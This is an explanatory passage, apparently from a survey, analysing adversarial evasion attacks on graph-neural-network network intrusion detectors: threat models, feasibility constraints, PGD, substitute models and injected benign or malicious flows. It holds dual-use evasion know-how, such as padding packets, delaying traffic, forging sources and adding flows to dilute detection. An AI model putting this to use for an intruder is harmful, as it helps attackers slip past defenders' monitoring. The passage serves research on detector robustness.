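An attacker who can't influence a detector's training can still try to evade the trained detector. Whether that would work on a real network depends on what the attacker knows about the detector and can do to the traffic. Papers often classify attacks by the attacker's knowledge alone, as white-box, grey-box or black-box, but Zhan and colleagues point out that many black-box attacks alter network data in ways that aren't possible in real traffic.

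| | The attacker changes real traffic | The attacker edits the model's input |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the whole model | A former employee with a copy of the detector works out which connections to add | A researcher uses the model's parameters to alter rows in a test file |
| Knows nothing about the model | An intruder sends ordinary web requests and hopes that they help | A researcher deletes random edges from a test graph |

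Deleting random edges requires no knowledge of the model, but an intruder would need control of the defender's own systems to do it.

### Levels of knowledge

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) describes an attacker's knowledge by how much the attacker knows about the training data, the feature set, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters.

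- A white-box attacker knows all four, and can therefore compute the model's gradients, which indicate how its output would respond to a small change in each input.
- A grey-box attacker knows some of them. For example, the attacker may know the features and the algorithm but have to collect substitute data and estimate the parameters.
- A black-box attacker knows none of them exactly, but may have a rough idea of what kind of features the detector uses.

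Many papers also assume that a black-box attacker can submit inputs to the model and observe the outputs. This assumption matters, so *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2023) divides black-box attacks by the kind of output the attacker receives. In a score-based attack, the attacker receives the model's confidence, such as 0.83 for "malicious", and can tell whether each change helped. In a decision-based attack, the attacker receives only the verdict. With enough verdicts, the attacker can train a substitute model and use white-box methods on it.

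An attacker who receives no output from the detector can either make blind changes, with inconsistent results, or train a substitute model on similar traffic and hope that whatever fools the substitute also fools the detector. Researchers can train both models on the same public dataset, but an intruder would have to find traffic that resembles the target's.

elShehaby and Matrawy also object to papers that call an attack black-box while assuming that the attacker knows the detector's features and how the defender computes them. Someone who attacks an image classifier knows that the input consists of pixels. An intruder on a network may not know whether the detector uses packet sizes, timings or something else. With a graph detector, the intruder may also not know the length of the time window or whether a node stands for an IP address or an address-port pair.

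### Whether an intruder can observe alerts

A detector normally reports its alerts to a security administrator's console. The intruder gets no reply, and can't tell a flow that passed as benign from one that raised an alarm nobody has read yet. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, identify three exceptions:

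- The defender may have connected the detector to a system that automatically blocks malicious traffic. The intruder can then check which packets reach a server outside the network, but has to know that the detector caused the blocking.
- The intruder may have access to the detector's logs or console. This is unlikely, and anyone with that much control over the defences has easier ways to avoid detection.
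- The organisation may use a commercial detector that the attacker can also buy and test in private. The attacker has to find out which product it is, pay for it and imitate the target's network.

An attacker who sees only whether traffic is blocked learns the detector's decisions but not its scores, and so cannot use score-based attacks. Buying the product gives the attacker much better feedback, but this is less useful against a graph detector, because the attacker would also need to imitate the other users' traffic.

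Testing a live detector is also slow and risky. Each query is suspicious traffic that another defence might notice, so a careful intruder would spread the queries over days or weeks. A graph detector's time window adds further delay, because queries in the same window could affect each other's results. If each query needs its own one-hour window, 100 queries take more than four days.

### The common threat model

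Apruzzese and colleagues assess how likely an attacker is to have each kind of knowledge or access:

| Knowledge or access | How realistic it is |
|---|---|
| Reading the training data | Possible in principle if the organisation trains its own detector, but the data is usually well protected. For a commercial product, the attacker would have to break into the vendor. |
| Adding to the training data | An intruder's traffic may enter the data for the next update, but the intruder can't check whether it did. |
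| Knowing the features | Partial knowledge is likely because many detectors use similar features. Full knowledge is unlikely. |
| Knowing the trained model | Unlikely |
| Receiving the detector's output | Little or none, unless the attacker can buy the same product |
| Editing the features directly | Unrealistic, because it requires control of the program that computes them |

The most realistic attacker therefore changes real traffic, can guess some of the features, and has neither feedback nor training data. Apruzzese and colleagues think that even attackers of average skill could carry out such an attack with few resources.

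The structural attack experiments on graph detectors assume nearly the same attacker. In the threat model of Venturi and colleagues, the attacker controls at least one machine in a company network and knows some of the other endpoints. The attacker assumes that a GNN monitors the traffic and that its features include timing and data volume, but can't access the flow exporter, the graph generator or the detector. Galli and colleagues start with one compromised host and state that the attacker can't observe the detector's predictions. Both papers call this a grey-box attack.

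An attacker who hijacks a laptop can influence more of the graph if each node represents a host and port rather than a host alone, because that one laptop can then appear as thousands of nodes.

An attacker's ability to change the graph also depends on where the defender records flows. Venturi and colleagues assume that all traffic passes through the border router. But in many offices, two computers on the same local network can communicate without going through it, and a connection that bypasses the router would add nothing to the graph.

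### From features back to traffic

A detector's input starts as traffic, $z$, which the exporter and later programs turn into features, $x = \varphi(z)$. An attacker changes the traffic with a transformation $T$, and the features become $\varphi(T(z))$. A researcher can instead add a change $\delta$ directly to the features. According to elShehaby and Matrawy, most research on evading network detectors does this.

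An intruder can't skip the traffic, and finding packets that produce exactly $x + \delta$ is often impossible. Pierazzi and colleagues write the result of a real change as

$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta$$

where $\eta$ stands for the side effects. Suppose a detector uses a flow's duration, total packets and total bytes, and an attacker wants to add 1,024 bytes without changing anything else, so that $\delta = (0, 0, 1024)$. The attacker sends the bytes as one extra TCP packet. The other machine acknowledges it with a packet of 40 bytes, and the exchange takes 0.01 seconds. The actual change is (0.01, 2, 1064), which gives $\eta = (0.01, 2, 40)$. These side effects may help the attacker or make the flow easier to detect.

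In a graph detector, $z$ is all the traffic in the time window, and most of it belongs to other people. The attacker can change only part of this traffic, but those changes may affect the embeddings of many other flows.

Pierazzi and colleagues listed four constraints on $T$ meant for any kind of input and tested them on Android apps. Venturi and colleagues applied the constraints to flow graphs.

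First, the transformation must be available to the attacker. An intruder can delay packets, add junk data or open new connections, but can't take back a packet that the router has already forwarded. Features of the replies, such as bytes received, depend on the other machine, though the intruder can influence them indirectly, for example by requesting a larger web page. A researcher who simulates a new connection by copying a benign flow and changing its addresses assumes that the new destination would reply as the old one did.

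The attack must also still work after the attacker modifies it. If an attacker slows a flood of requests until it resembles ordinary browsing, the flood may no longer overload the server, and classifying it as benign would be correct. An arbitrary change to a packet's header can make the receiving machine discard the packet. Adversarial attacks that only add flows largely avoid this problem because they leave the malicious flows unchanged.

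Plausibility means the new traffic should look normal to a person who inspects it. Venturi and colleagues argue that this is easy, since a single packet is enough to create a flow. But flows that look normal individually can look suspicious together. For example, a computer that suddenly contacts many random machines on its own network resembles a port scanner, and a simple rule that counts new connections might catch it.

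Finally, the change must survive preprocessing, which here means any step before classification that could undo it. A firewall may drop the added packets. Some routers record only a sample of packets. If a router samples one in 1,000, an added packet has a 0.1% chance of entering the graph. Exporters may also limit how much time one flow record covers. With a 60-second limit, an attacker who stretches a connection to 1,024 seconds would produce 18 flow records instead of one long one.

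### Flows that can't exist

Directly editing features can easily produce a flow that no sequence of packets could generate. For example, the feature attack that Venturi and colleagues tested adds the same fixed amount, between 1 and 1,024, to one or more of four features: duration, incoming bytes, outgoing bytes and total packets. An attacker can increase each of these by delaying packets or sending junk data, but can't always increase several by the same amount at once.

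If the attack adds 1,024 packets and no bytes to a flow with 5 packets and 300 bytes, the flow has 1,029 packets but still only 300 bytes. Every IPv4 packet has a header of at least 20 bytes, so 1,029 packets need at least 20,580 bytes. If the attack also adds 1,024 bytes in each direction, the total is 2,348 bytes, which is still far too low. Eight of the attack's 15 feature combinations include the packet count, so at the largest step, more than half of them make a small flow like this one impossible.

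Other impossible changes include:

- A TCP packet of more than 64 kilobytes.
- A protocol number that doesn't belong to any protocol.
- TCP flags on a flow that uses a different protocol.
- A yes-or-no feature with a value above 1.
- A longer duration with shorter gaps between packets, unless the flow also has more packets. Five packets one second apart last four seconds. At half-second gaps, the same duration takes nine packets.

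A detector might misclassify flows that could never occur in real traffic because it has never had to classify anything like them. Such errors don't show that an intruder could evade the detector. Testing with these flows could also make the detector look more robust than it is, since a strange combination of values may be easier to detect than a realistic variation.

### Which changes to the graph are feasible

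Venturi and colleagues consider five changes to a flow graph. The table lists edge addition twice, because adding an edge is much harder from a machine the attacker doesn't control.

| Change | What the attacker would have to do | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|
| Add an edge from a compromised host | Send at least one packet to another endpoint | Yes |
| Add an edge from another host | Send a packet with a forged source address | Only if no filter stops it |
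| Add a node | Contact an address or port that isn't in the graph | Yes |
| Delete an edge | Remove a flow record from the exporter or the graph generator | No |
| Delete a node | Remove every flow record for an endpoint | No |
| Rewire an edge | Delete one edge and add another | No, because it includes a deletion |

An attacker can add flows because anyone on the network can make the exporter record more of them. Once a flow is recorded, only someone with access to the defender's systems can remove the record.

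An attacker can add an edge from someone else's machine by sending a TCP connection request with that machine's address as the source. The destination replies to the real machine, which most likely ignores the reply, but these two packets are enough to create a flow record. If the attacker also controls the destination, they can simulate a complete conversation between the two machines. Many networks filter out forged addresses, so Venturi and colleagues left this attack out of their experiments.

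Defenders can't easily keep new nodes out of the graph. Excluding all outside addresses would make the detector miss attacks from outside. When nodes are address-port pairs, contacting an unused port creates a new node, and the defender can't easily list all legitimate ports in advance.

In a line graph, one added flow can create many links. If the compromised endpoint has 50 flows and the destination has 200, one new flow between them can create as many as 250 links.

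The rule against deletions applies only to existing flows, so an attacker can still plan an attack that produces fewer flows. Malware that contacts its control server 60 times an hour could keep one connection open instead, which would replace 60 edges with a single long flow. This also changes the features of the malicious traffic, so it isn't a purely structural attack.

An attacker can do something similar to rewiring even more easily by using a new source port for each probe, as in the earlier port-scan example. If nodes include ports, this can break up the scan's star without sending more traffic or changing any flow's duration or bytes. Venturi and colleagues didn't test this attack, although it satisfies all four constraints at least as well as the ones they did test.

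### The dispute over white-box tests

White-box tests assume that the attacker has a copy of the detector. The usual reason for running them, when intruders almost never have a copy, is Kerckhoffs' principle, which holds that a system should remain secure even if the attacker knows how it works. The design can leak through a departing employee or a break-in at the vendor, and a skilled attacker can guess many of the features. A detector that is safe only while its design stays secret could fail without warning.

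White-box tests can also set a limit on what weaker attackers could achieve. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that if no permitted change to the features fools the model, no permitted change to real traffic can, because any change to the traffic produces some change in the features. A feature change that fools the model doesn't guarantee that a real attack exists, since many feature changes don't correspond to any real traffic.

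However, the proof is about whether an attack exists, and gradient methods can fail to find one that does. It also depends on the test allowing every feature change that real traffic could cause. Tests often allow only small changes, as is usual for images, where a large change would be visible. An intruder can add thousands of bytes to a flow, so a detector that withstands small changes may still fail. Likewise, a white-box test that alters features but leaves the graph fixed can't rule out attacks that add flows.

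Critics reply that a worst-case attack that nobody can carry out is a poor guide to deployment. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, argue from real-world evidence that attackers use simple tactics against machine learning systems. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, add that researchers often study a model in isolation, while in practice it is part of a larger system. Defences against gradient attacks also take computing time and can reduce accuracy on ordinary traffic.

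*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that most such defences aren't worthwhile for network detectors. It cites earlier work that found no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an attacker who evades a detector doesn't trigger an alert, and even a victim who discovers the intrusion later may be unable to tell how the attacker chose the traffic.

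Attackers may also be able to do similar damage without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could try random changes, keep the best one and repeat. This is a reasonable concern for a malware scanner that attackers can run on their own files, but network intruders seldom get the feedback this method needs.

An attacker's knowledge of the model can also go out of date. elShehaby and Matrawy found that continuous retraining, even without adversarial examples, can make gradient-based attacks less effective. An attacker with an old copy of the detector may therefore be less dangerous than the attacker in a white-box test, who has the current model.

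Much of this dispute comes from assuming that white-box attacks must be unrealistic in every other way too. Pierazzi and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of an Android malware detector but allowed only changes that produced real, installable apps. The attack still worked, and took a few minutes per app on average. In a similar test of a graph detector, the attacker would use full knowledge of the model to choose among flows that an intruder could send. Venturi and colleagues chose the destinations of their added flows at random, so an informed attacker could probably do more damage with the same number of flows.

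## Attacks that alter the features of flows

An intruder can disguise malicious connections by padding packets with junk data or sending them more slowly. The same machines still communicate, so the graph keeps its shape, but the values in the flow records change. Pujol-Perich and colleagues argue that graph detectors should withstand these changes because an attack's purpose determines its pattern of connections.

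### Larger packets and longer gaps

Their detector uses the host-connection graph described earlier, in which hosts and flows are both nodes. Each flow node starts with the flow's features, and each host node starts with a vector of ones. In every round of message passing, a small neural network computes a message for each edge, with separate weights for source-to-flow and flow-to-destination edges. Each node's vector is then updated with the average of its messages. After the last round, another network classifies each flow from its final vector.

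They compared this model with four that classify each flow separately. These were a multilayer perceptron (MLP, an ordinary neural network), AdaBoost (a combination of many weak classifiers), a random forest and ID3 (a single decision tree). On unaltered CIC-IDS2017 traffic, the F1 scores for some of the classes were:

| Class | MLP | AdaBoost | Random forest | ID3 | GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
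| Benign | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DDoS | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Port scan | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| SSH password guessing | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Web password guessing | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Cross-site scripting | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.83 |

Pujol-Perich and colleagues added up to 200 bytes to the packet size of the malicious flows. In a separate experiment, they added up to two seconds to the gaps between packets. The GNN's F1 score did not change in either experiment, while the other models' scores fell by up to 50%. They plot these results as curves without giving exact scores.

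They call the GNN "completely robust" to these changes, but the comparison with other models is weak. The MLP and AdaBoost already failed on most attacks in unaltered traffic, so the only effective models left for comparison were the two built from decision trees. Small changes fool decision trees especially easily because each branch compares a feature with a fixed threshold. Testing an effective neural network that doesn't use a graph would show how much of the robustness comes from the graph, but the experiment didn't include one.

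### What the neighbours contribute

The usual explanation for the robustness is that a GNN also uses the flows around the altered one. Benign flows dilute the attacker's changes, just as they dilute the attack itself in the earlier drift example. If an endpoint has $b$ benign and $m$ malicious flows and the attacker adds $\delta$ to a feature of every malicious flow, the average moves by

$$\frac{m}{b+m}\,\delta$$

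If an endpoint has 90 benign and 10 malicious flows, the average moves by a tenth of $\delta$, but if all its flows are malicious, the average moves by the full $\delta$.

In the port scan from the first section, A:40000 sends three probes. One reaches V:443, which also receives an ordinary customer's visit. If the attacker adds 0.10 to the scaled byte count of every probe, the average at A:40000 rises by the full 0.10, from 0.04 to 0.14. The average at V:443 rises only from 0.40 to 0.45, because it includes the customer's unchanged visit.

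Pujol-Perich and colleagues altered all the malicious flows at once, so each malicious flow's malicious neighbours changed too. Only its benign neighbours and the pattern of connections stayed the same. That pattern may be less useful to their model than they suggest. They describe a DDoS attack as a massive number of connections to one target, but their model averages its messages, so, like E-GraphSAGE, it can't count identical flows.

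### Fixed changes to duration, bytes and packets

Venturi and colleagues ran a broader test on E-GraphSAGE and LineGraphSAGE. They used the feature attack from the previous section, which had already succeeded against random forests. It adds a fixed amount to the duration, bytes or packets of malicious flows. They tried 15 combinations of features with nine amounts from 1 to 1,024, producing 135 altered versions of each test set.

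On CTU-13, the random forest's average detection rate fell to about 0.1 at the largest step. Both graph models' detection rates stayed high and declined slightly only at the largest steps. On ToN-IoT, the random forest's detection rate fell less, and neither graph model's rate dropped.

This is good evidence that an attack designed for random forests doesn't automatically work on GNNs. However, Venturi and colleagues chose the changes in advance and didn't adjust them to exploit weaknesses in the graph models.

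The averages could also hide successful attacks. At each step, the CTU-13 score averages 75 results, one for each pairing of five botnets with 15 combinations of features. If one result fell from 0.93 to zero, the average would drop by only about 0.012. An intruder needs only one combination that works, so the lowest detection rate for each botnet would be more informative.

The results also raise doubts about whether neighbours explain the robustness. In the test graph for the Neris botnet, 20,284 malicious flows come from 13,755 compromised endpoints, or about 1.5 per endpoint. Most sources therefore have few flows to average, although the destinations may have more. LineGraphSAGE also keeps a flow's own features separate from the average of its neighbours, so the altered features reach the classifier undiluted. If dilution were the main protection, LineGraphSAGE should have been less robust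 than E-GraphSAGE, but the two were about equal.

Feature scaling could explain the results at least as well. Suppose outgoing bytes have a standard deviation of 50,000, and an attacker adds 1,024 bytes to a flow of 300. If a neural network receives the byte count divided by its standard deviation, its input changes by only 0.02. But a decision tree that splits at 500 bytes sends the flow down a different branch. The random forest can therefore misclassify the flow while a neural network's output barely changes, whether or not that network uses a graph. Venturi and colleagues didn't test a neural network that classifies each flow alone, so their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

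In the drift experiments in *MalMoE*, a model that relied on average flow features failed once those features shifted. This result also suggests that averaging is a weak defence against larger changes. But the shifts affected benign traffic too, so they were not an evasion attack.

Other papers report similar robustness. Venturi and colleagues cite a GraphSAGE model that detects attacks on individual computers. It missed 4% of attacks before feature changes and 7% afterwards. *On adversarial attack detection in intrusion detection system with graph neural network* (2026) presents AEDGNN, whose accuracy on altered samples from CSE-CIC-IDS2018 was 26% to 59% higher than that of classic machine learning models. *Adversarial Hierarchical-Aware Edge Attention Learning Method for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) reports that attacks on its graph detector succeeded 1.45% of the time on the same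 dataset. These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how thoroughly the attacker searched for a change that worked, because a low success rate can mean either a strong detector or a weak attack.

### Attacking through a substitute model

An attacker can search for such changes without a copy of the detector. In *Hierarchical Adversarial Attacks Against Graph-Neural-Network-Based IoT Network Intrusion Detection System* (2021), Zhou, Liang and colleagues train a substitute, which they call a shadow GNN, look for changes that fool it, and then use those changes on the real detector. According to Venturi and colleagues, the attacker builds the shadow model from intercepted network packets.

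To keep the changes small, the attacker has to choose both which features to alter and which nodes to attack. For the features, Zhou and colleagues use a saliency map, which estimates how strongly the model's output responds to each feature. In its simplest form, the saliency of feature $j$ at node $i$ is

$$S_{ij} = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_{ij}}\right|$$

where $f(x)$ is the output for the class of interest. The attacker alters the features with the highest values.

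For the nodes, they use a random walk with restart. An imaginary walker starts at one node and moves along random edges, but at each step returns to the start with probability $c$. In the long run, the share of time that the walker spends at each node satisfies

$$r = (1-c)\,W r + c\,e$$

Here $W$ contains the probabilities of moving between nodes, and $e$ is 1 for the starting node and 0 for the rest. A high value in $r$ means a node is closely connected to the starting node. The algorithm combines this structural information with changes in the model's loss, a measure of its error, to find vulnerable nodes.

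They tested the attack on UNSW-SOSR2019, a dataset of traffic from internet-of-things devices, against two general-purpose GNNs. One was a graph convolutional network (GCN), in which each node takes a weighted average of its neighbours' vectors. The other was JK-Net, which combines the outputs of several layers. The attack lowered the precision of both by more than 30%. According to Venturi and colleagues, precision fell from 0.85 to 0.5 in the worst case.

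This shows that a targeted feature attack can damage a GNN, but precision doesn't measure how many attacks escaped detection. Suppose a detector catches 850 of 1,000 malicious flows and raises 150 false alarms, so its precision is 0.85. Precision would fall to 0.5 if the detector still caught all 850 but raised 850 false alarms, which would give the security team more alerts to check but wouldn't help an intruder avoid detection. It would also fall to 0.5 if the detector still raised 150 false alarms but caught only 150 malicious flows, in which case 700 more would escape detection.

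Zhou and colleagues' method may produce both false negatives and false positives. *Use of Graph Neural Networks in Aiding Defensive Cyber Operations* (2024) summarises the attack as able to disguise malicious packets as regular ones "or vice versa". The detection rate on malicious flows would show how much the attack helps an intruder hide.

Choosing the most vulnerable nodes may also be unrealistic. Venturi and colleagues limit their attacker to machines already compromised, because an intruder might not control the most vulnerable ones. The choice of nodes can make a big difference. *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2020) altered at most 1% of the nodes and changed each selected feature by a constant amount that didn't depend on the model. The attack was still effective against GCN and JK-Net, though the tests were outside network security. A fixed change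 can therefore work if the attacker is free to choose where to apply it, but an intruder on one hijacked laptop doesn't have that freedom.

### Projected gradient descent

An attacker with a full copy of the detector can calculate how to change each feature. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which makes many small changes and keeps their total within a limit. Let $x^t$ be the features after $t$ steps, $y$ the true label, $f$ the detector and $L$ the loss, which is higher when the detector's output is further from the true label. Each step computes

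$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x} L(f(x^{t}), y)\right)\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether raising or lowering each feature would increase the loss, and the step size $\alpha$ sets how far each feature moves. In the usual version, the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ then moves any feature more than $\epsilon$ from its original value back to that limit.

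Suppose a malicious flow has two scaled features, (0.20, −0.50), and the attack uses $\alpha = 0.06$ and $\epsilon = 0.10$. If raising the first feature and lowering the second both increase the loss, one step gives (0.26, −0.56). A second step would give (0.32, −0.62), but the projection limits each feature's total change to $\epsilon$, so the result is (0.30, −0.60).

PGD is usually a white-box attack, but *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) notes that an attacker can also run it through a substitute model.

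In a graph model, the gradient includes the effects of neighbouring flows. An intruder could therefore exploit the neighbours that should make a graph detector robust, altering other flows from the same endpoint while leaving the most important malicious flow untouched. *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025) uses this idea on sensor networks. It selects a limited number of a target's neighbours by their influence on the target's classification, then applies PGD to their features.

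### REAL-IoT's results

Zhan and colleagues used PGD against Anomal-E, E-GraphSAGE and CAGN-GAT Fusion, all trained on their merged dataset. They report accuracy, precision, recall, F1 and AUC. AUC is the probability that the detector gives a random malicious flow a higher score than a random benign one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The false-positive rates below are approximate values calculated from the other scores:

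| Detector | $\epsilon$ | Accuracy | Recall | F1 | AUC | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomal-E | No attack | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.85 | Under 1% |
| Anomal-E | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.74 | Under 1% |
| Anomal-E | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 95% |
| Anomal-E | 0.10 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 100% |
| Anomal-E | 0.20 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 100% |
| E-GraphSAGE | No attack | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 4% |
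| E-GraphSAGE | 0.3 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 3% |
| E-GraphSAGE | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 9% |
| E-GraphSAGE | 0.7 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 40% |
| CAGN-GAT Fusion | No attack | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 3% |
| CAGN-GAT Fusion | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 4% |
| CAGN-GAT Fusion | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 5% |
| CAGN-GAT Fusion | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 10% |
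| CAGN-GAT Fusion | 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 17% |

Zhan and colleagues conclude from the falls in accuracy and F1 that PGD did more damage than their black-box attacks on the graph's structure. Both measures combine missed attacks with false alarms, although the three detectors failed in different ways.

E-GraphSAGE's accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.73 at the largest limit, but its recall rose from 0.83 to 0.91, so the loss of accuracy came entirely from false alarms. Its AUC hardly changed, which means it still ranked malicious flows above benign ones about as well as before. Scores for both kinds of flow had apparently risen together, and a higher alarm threshold would probably have restored much of the lost accuracy.

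The attack also seems to have been poorly targeted. PGD is supposed to increase the detector's error, yet at $\epsilon = 0.3$ E-GraphSAGE became slightly more accurate, possibly because the attack increased the total loss over all flows. More than half of the flows were benign, and benign and malicious flows shared endpoints, so changes that made many benign flows look malicious could also have made some malicious flows easier to detect. This explanation can't be checked because Zhan and colleagues don't report the step size, the number of steps or which flows and features they altered.

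CAGN-GAT Fusion did miss more attacks. Its recall fell from 0.74 to 0.54, which means at least 27% of the malicious flows it had caught now escaped. False alarms also increased, and the AUC fell to 0.66, so a different threshold wouldn't solve the problem. This is the clearest evidence in these tests that altered features can help malicious traffic evade a graph detector.

Anomal-E had a recall of only 0.10 on unaltered traffic, so an evasion attack had few detections to defeat. This recall conflicts with its earlier F1 of 0.977 on the merged data. From $\epsilon = 0.10$ onwards, Anomal-E flagged every flow, which raised its F1 from 0.17 to 0.35 even though it no longer distinguished attacks from benign traffic.

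A plausible reason for this is that Anomal-E's final stage looks for unusual flows, and arbitrary changes to features tend to make flows unusual. The version that Zhan and colleagues selected for their main comparison uses a histogram-based detector, which has no useful gradient for PGD. If the attack tests used the same version, PGD must have maximised some other loss, probably one from the GNN that computes the embeddings. Such an attack could easily disrupt the embeddings without making malicious flows look benign.

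The three sets of results aren't directly comparable either. Zhan and colleagues tested Anomal-E only up to $\epsilon = 0.20$ and E-GraphSAGE only at 0.3 and above. The scores imply that about 21% of the flows in Anomal-E's test were malicious, compared with roughly 45% in the other two, so the detectors can't all have been tested on the same data.

### Evasion and induced false alarms

Han, Blanc and colleagues distinguish between attacks that evade a GNN detector and attacks that induce alarm fatigue, in which analysts receive so many false alarms that they stop investigating alarms properly. An attacker needs different abilities for each and benefits from each in a different way.

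An intruder who wants to evade detection has to make malicious flows look benign, and already controls those flows. Raising the false-positive rate is harder because the detector has to misclassify other users' benign traffic. An experiment can alter benign rows in a test file, but a real intruder can't change how many bytes another user's computer downloads. The intruder can only cause false positives through flows that share endpoints with benign traffic, because those flows change the averages the detector uses to classify it.

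If an attacker did manage this on a network with a million benign flows and 1,000 malicious ones, E-GraphSAGE's false alarms would increase from about 40,000 to 400,000, while its correct alarms would rise from 830 to 910. No security team could investigate that many false alarms, but the team would know that something was wrong, which a careful intruder wants to avoid. Tests should therefore report recall on the altered malicious flows separately from false alarms on benign flows that the attacker couldn't touch.

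### Whether the altered flows could exist

Attackers could make most of the changes that Pujol-Perich and colleagues tested. They can add 200 bytes to a packet unless it is already close to the network's maximum size. Adding delays is also easy, but it can make a flooding attack ineffective. An extra two seconds between packets lengthens a 1,000-packet flow by about 33 minutes. Slowloris, another denial-of-service attack in the same dataset, keeps connections open with slow, incomplete requests, so it could still work with these delays.

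Long delays can also change the graph, because an exporter with a time limit would split the flow into several records, each a separate edge or node. The experiment keeps one record per flow, so it doesn't cover this effect, which could help or hurt the attacker. Venturi and colleagues' fixed steps have the problem described in the previous section, because they produce some impossible combinations of packets and bytes.

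PGD is much more likely to produce impossible flows because it can lower features as well as raise them, and treats each one as a separate number. Zhan and colleagues use features such as protocol numbers, TCP flags, packet counts and durations, and scale them by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If they applied PGD to these scaled values, as the sizes of $\epsilon$ suggest, then an $\epsilon$ of 0.7 means 0.7 standard deviations.

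If the packet count has a standard deviation of 100, PGD with $\epsilon = 0.7$ could remove 70 packets from a flow that has only five. If half the flows used TCP (protocol 6) and half used UDP (protocol 17), the standard deviation would be 5.5, and PGD could turn TCP into protocol 9.85. PGD could also change the meaning of the TCP flags, because the number encodes a set of yes-or-no values. Adding 4 to a value of 27 would add a reset flag, which indicates that one machine abruptly ended the connection.

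A more realistic version of PGD would alter only the attacker's own flows and replace the limit $\epsilon$ with the set of flows that the attacker can produce. For example, suppose that packets on a network have between 40 and 1,500 bytes, and a flow has five outgoing packets with 300 bytes in total. If the attacker adds ten packets, the new total must be between 700 and 15,300 bytes. Standard PGD can violate this constraint because it changes the packet count and the byte count independently.

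Another option is to alter the packets and let the exporter compute the features. *PLAA* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a packet-level attack on neural network detectors. For a graph detector, the test would also have to rebuild the graph after each change, because a flow may split or move into another time window. None of the feature attacks on E-GraphSAGE described here did this, so the detector's resistance to realistic changes chosen to fool it remains largely unknown.

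## Attacks that add flows and hosts to the graph

An intruder can also leave the malicious flows unchanged and add other traffic around them. For example, a machine scanning a network could load a few web pages from the same ports so that the graph around each probe looks more like ordinary use. Venturi and colleagues designed four such attacks and tested three of them on E-GraphSAGE and LineGraphSAGE.

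### What the attacker adds

Each attack adds flows to the graph, and a node is an address-port pair:

| Attack | Source of the added flows | Destination | Traffic | Amount tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra benign flows | Compromised nodes | Random existing nodes | Benign | 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 per compromised node |
| Extra malicious flows | Compromised nodes | Random existing nodes | Malicious | 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 per compromised node |
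| Forged sources | Nodes the attacker doesn't control | Random existing nodes | Benign | Not tested |
| New nodes | Compromised nodes | Nodes that weren't in the graph | Benign | 1, 5, 10, 100 or 1,000 new nodes, with 1, 5 or 20 flows to each |

Extra benign flows make the area around a compromised node look more harmless. Extra malicious flows may go unnoticed among the ordinary traffic at their destination, or they may make that traffic look malicious and overwhelm the defender with false alarms. Venturi and colleagues measured only the detection rate under attack, so their results don't show whether false alarms increased.

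The simulated attacks used altered copies of flows from the test set. Each extra benign flow kept the destination and features of a real benign flow but had a compromised node as its source. This is fairly realistic, because the same server answers the same kind of request. Each extra malicious flow was a copy of a malicious flow with the destination of a random benign one, which assumes that the new target would respond as the old one did. For attacks on LineGraphSAGE, the flows were added to the flow graph before it was converted to a line graph.

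### How a benign flow hides a malicious one

E-GraphSAGE averages the flows at each node, so an added benign flow dilutes the malicious ones. Suppose a node has $m$ malicious flows, each with the value 0.9 for some feature, and the attacker adds $b$ benign flows with the value 0.1. The average becomes

$$\frac{0.9\,m + 0.1\,b}{m + b}$$

| Malicious flows at the node | Average before the attack | 1 benign flow added | 5 added | 20 added |
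|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.233 | 0.138 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.827 | 0.633 | 0.367 |
| 23 | 0.900 | 0.867 | 0.757 | 0.528 |
| 100 | 0.900 | 0.892 | 0.862 | 0.767 |

Adding one benign flow lowers the average to 0.5 at a node with one malicious flow, but only to 0.892 at a node with 100 malicious flows. The attacker would have to add 100 benign flows to lower the second node's average to 0.5.

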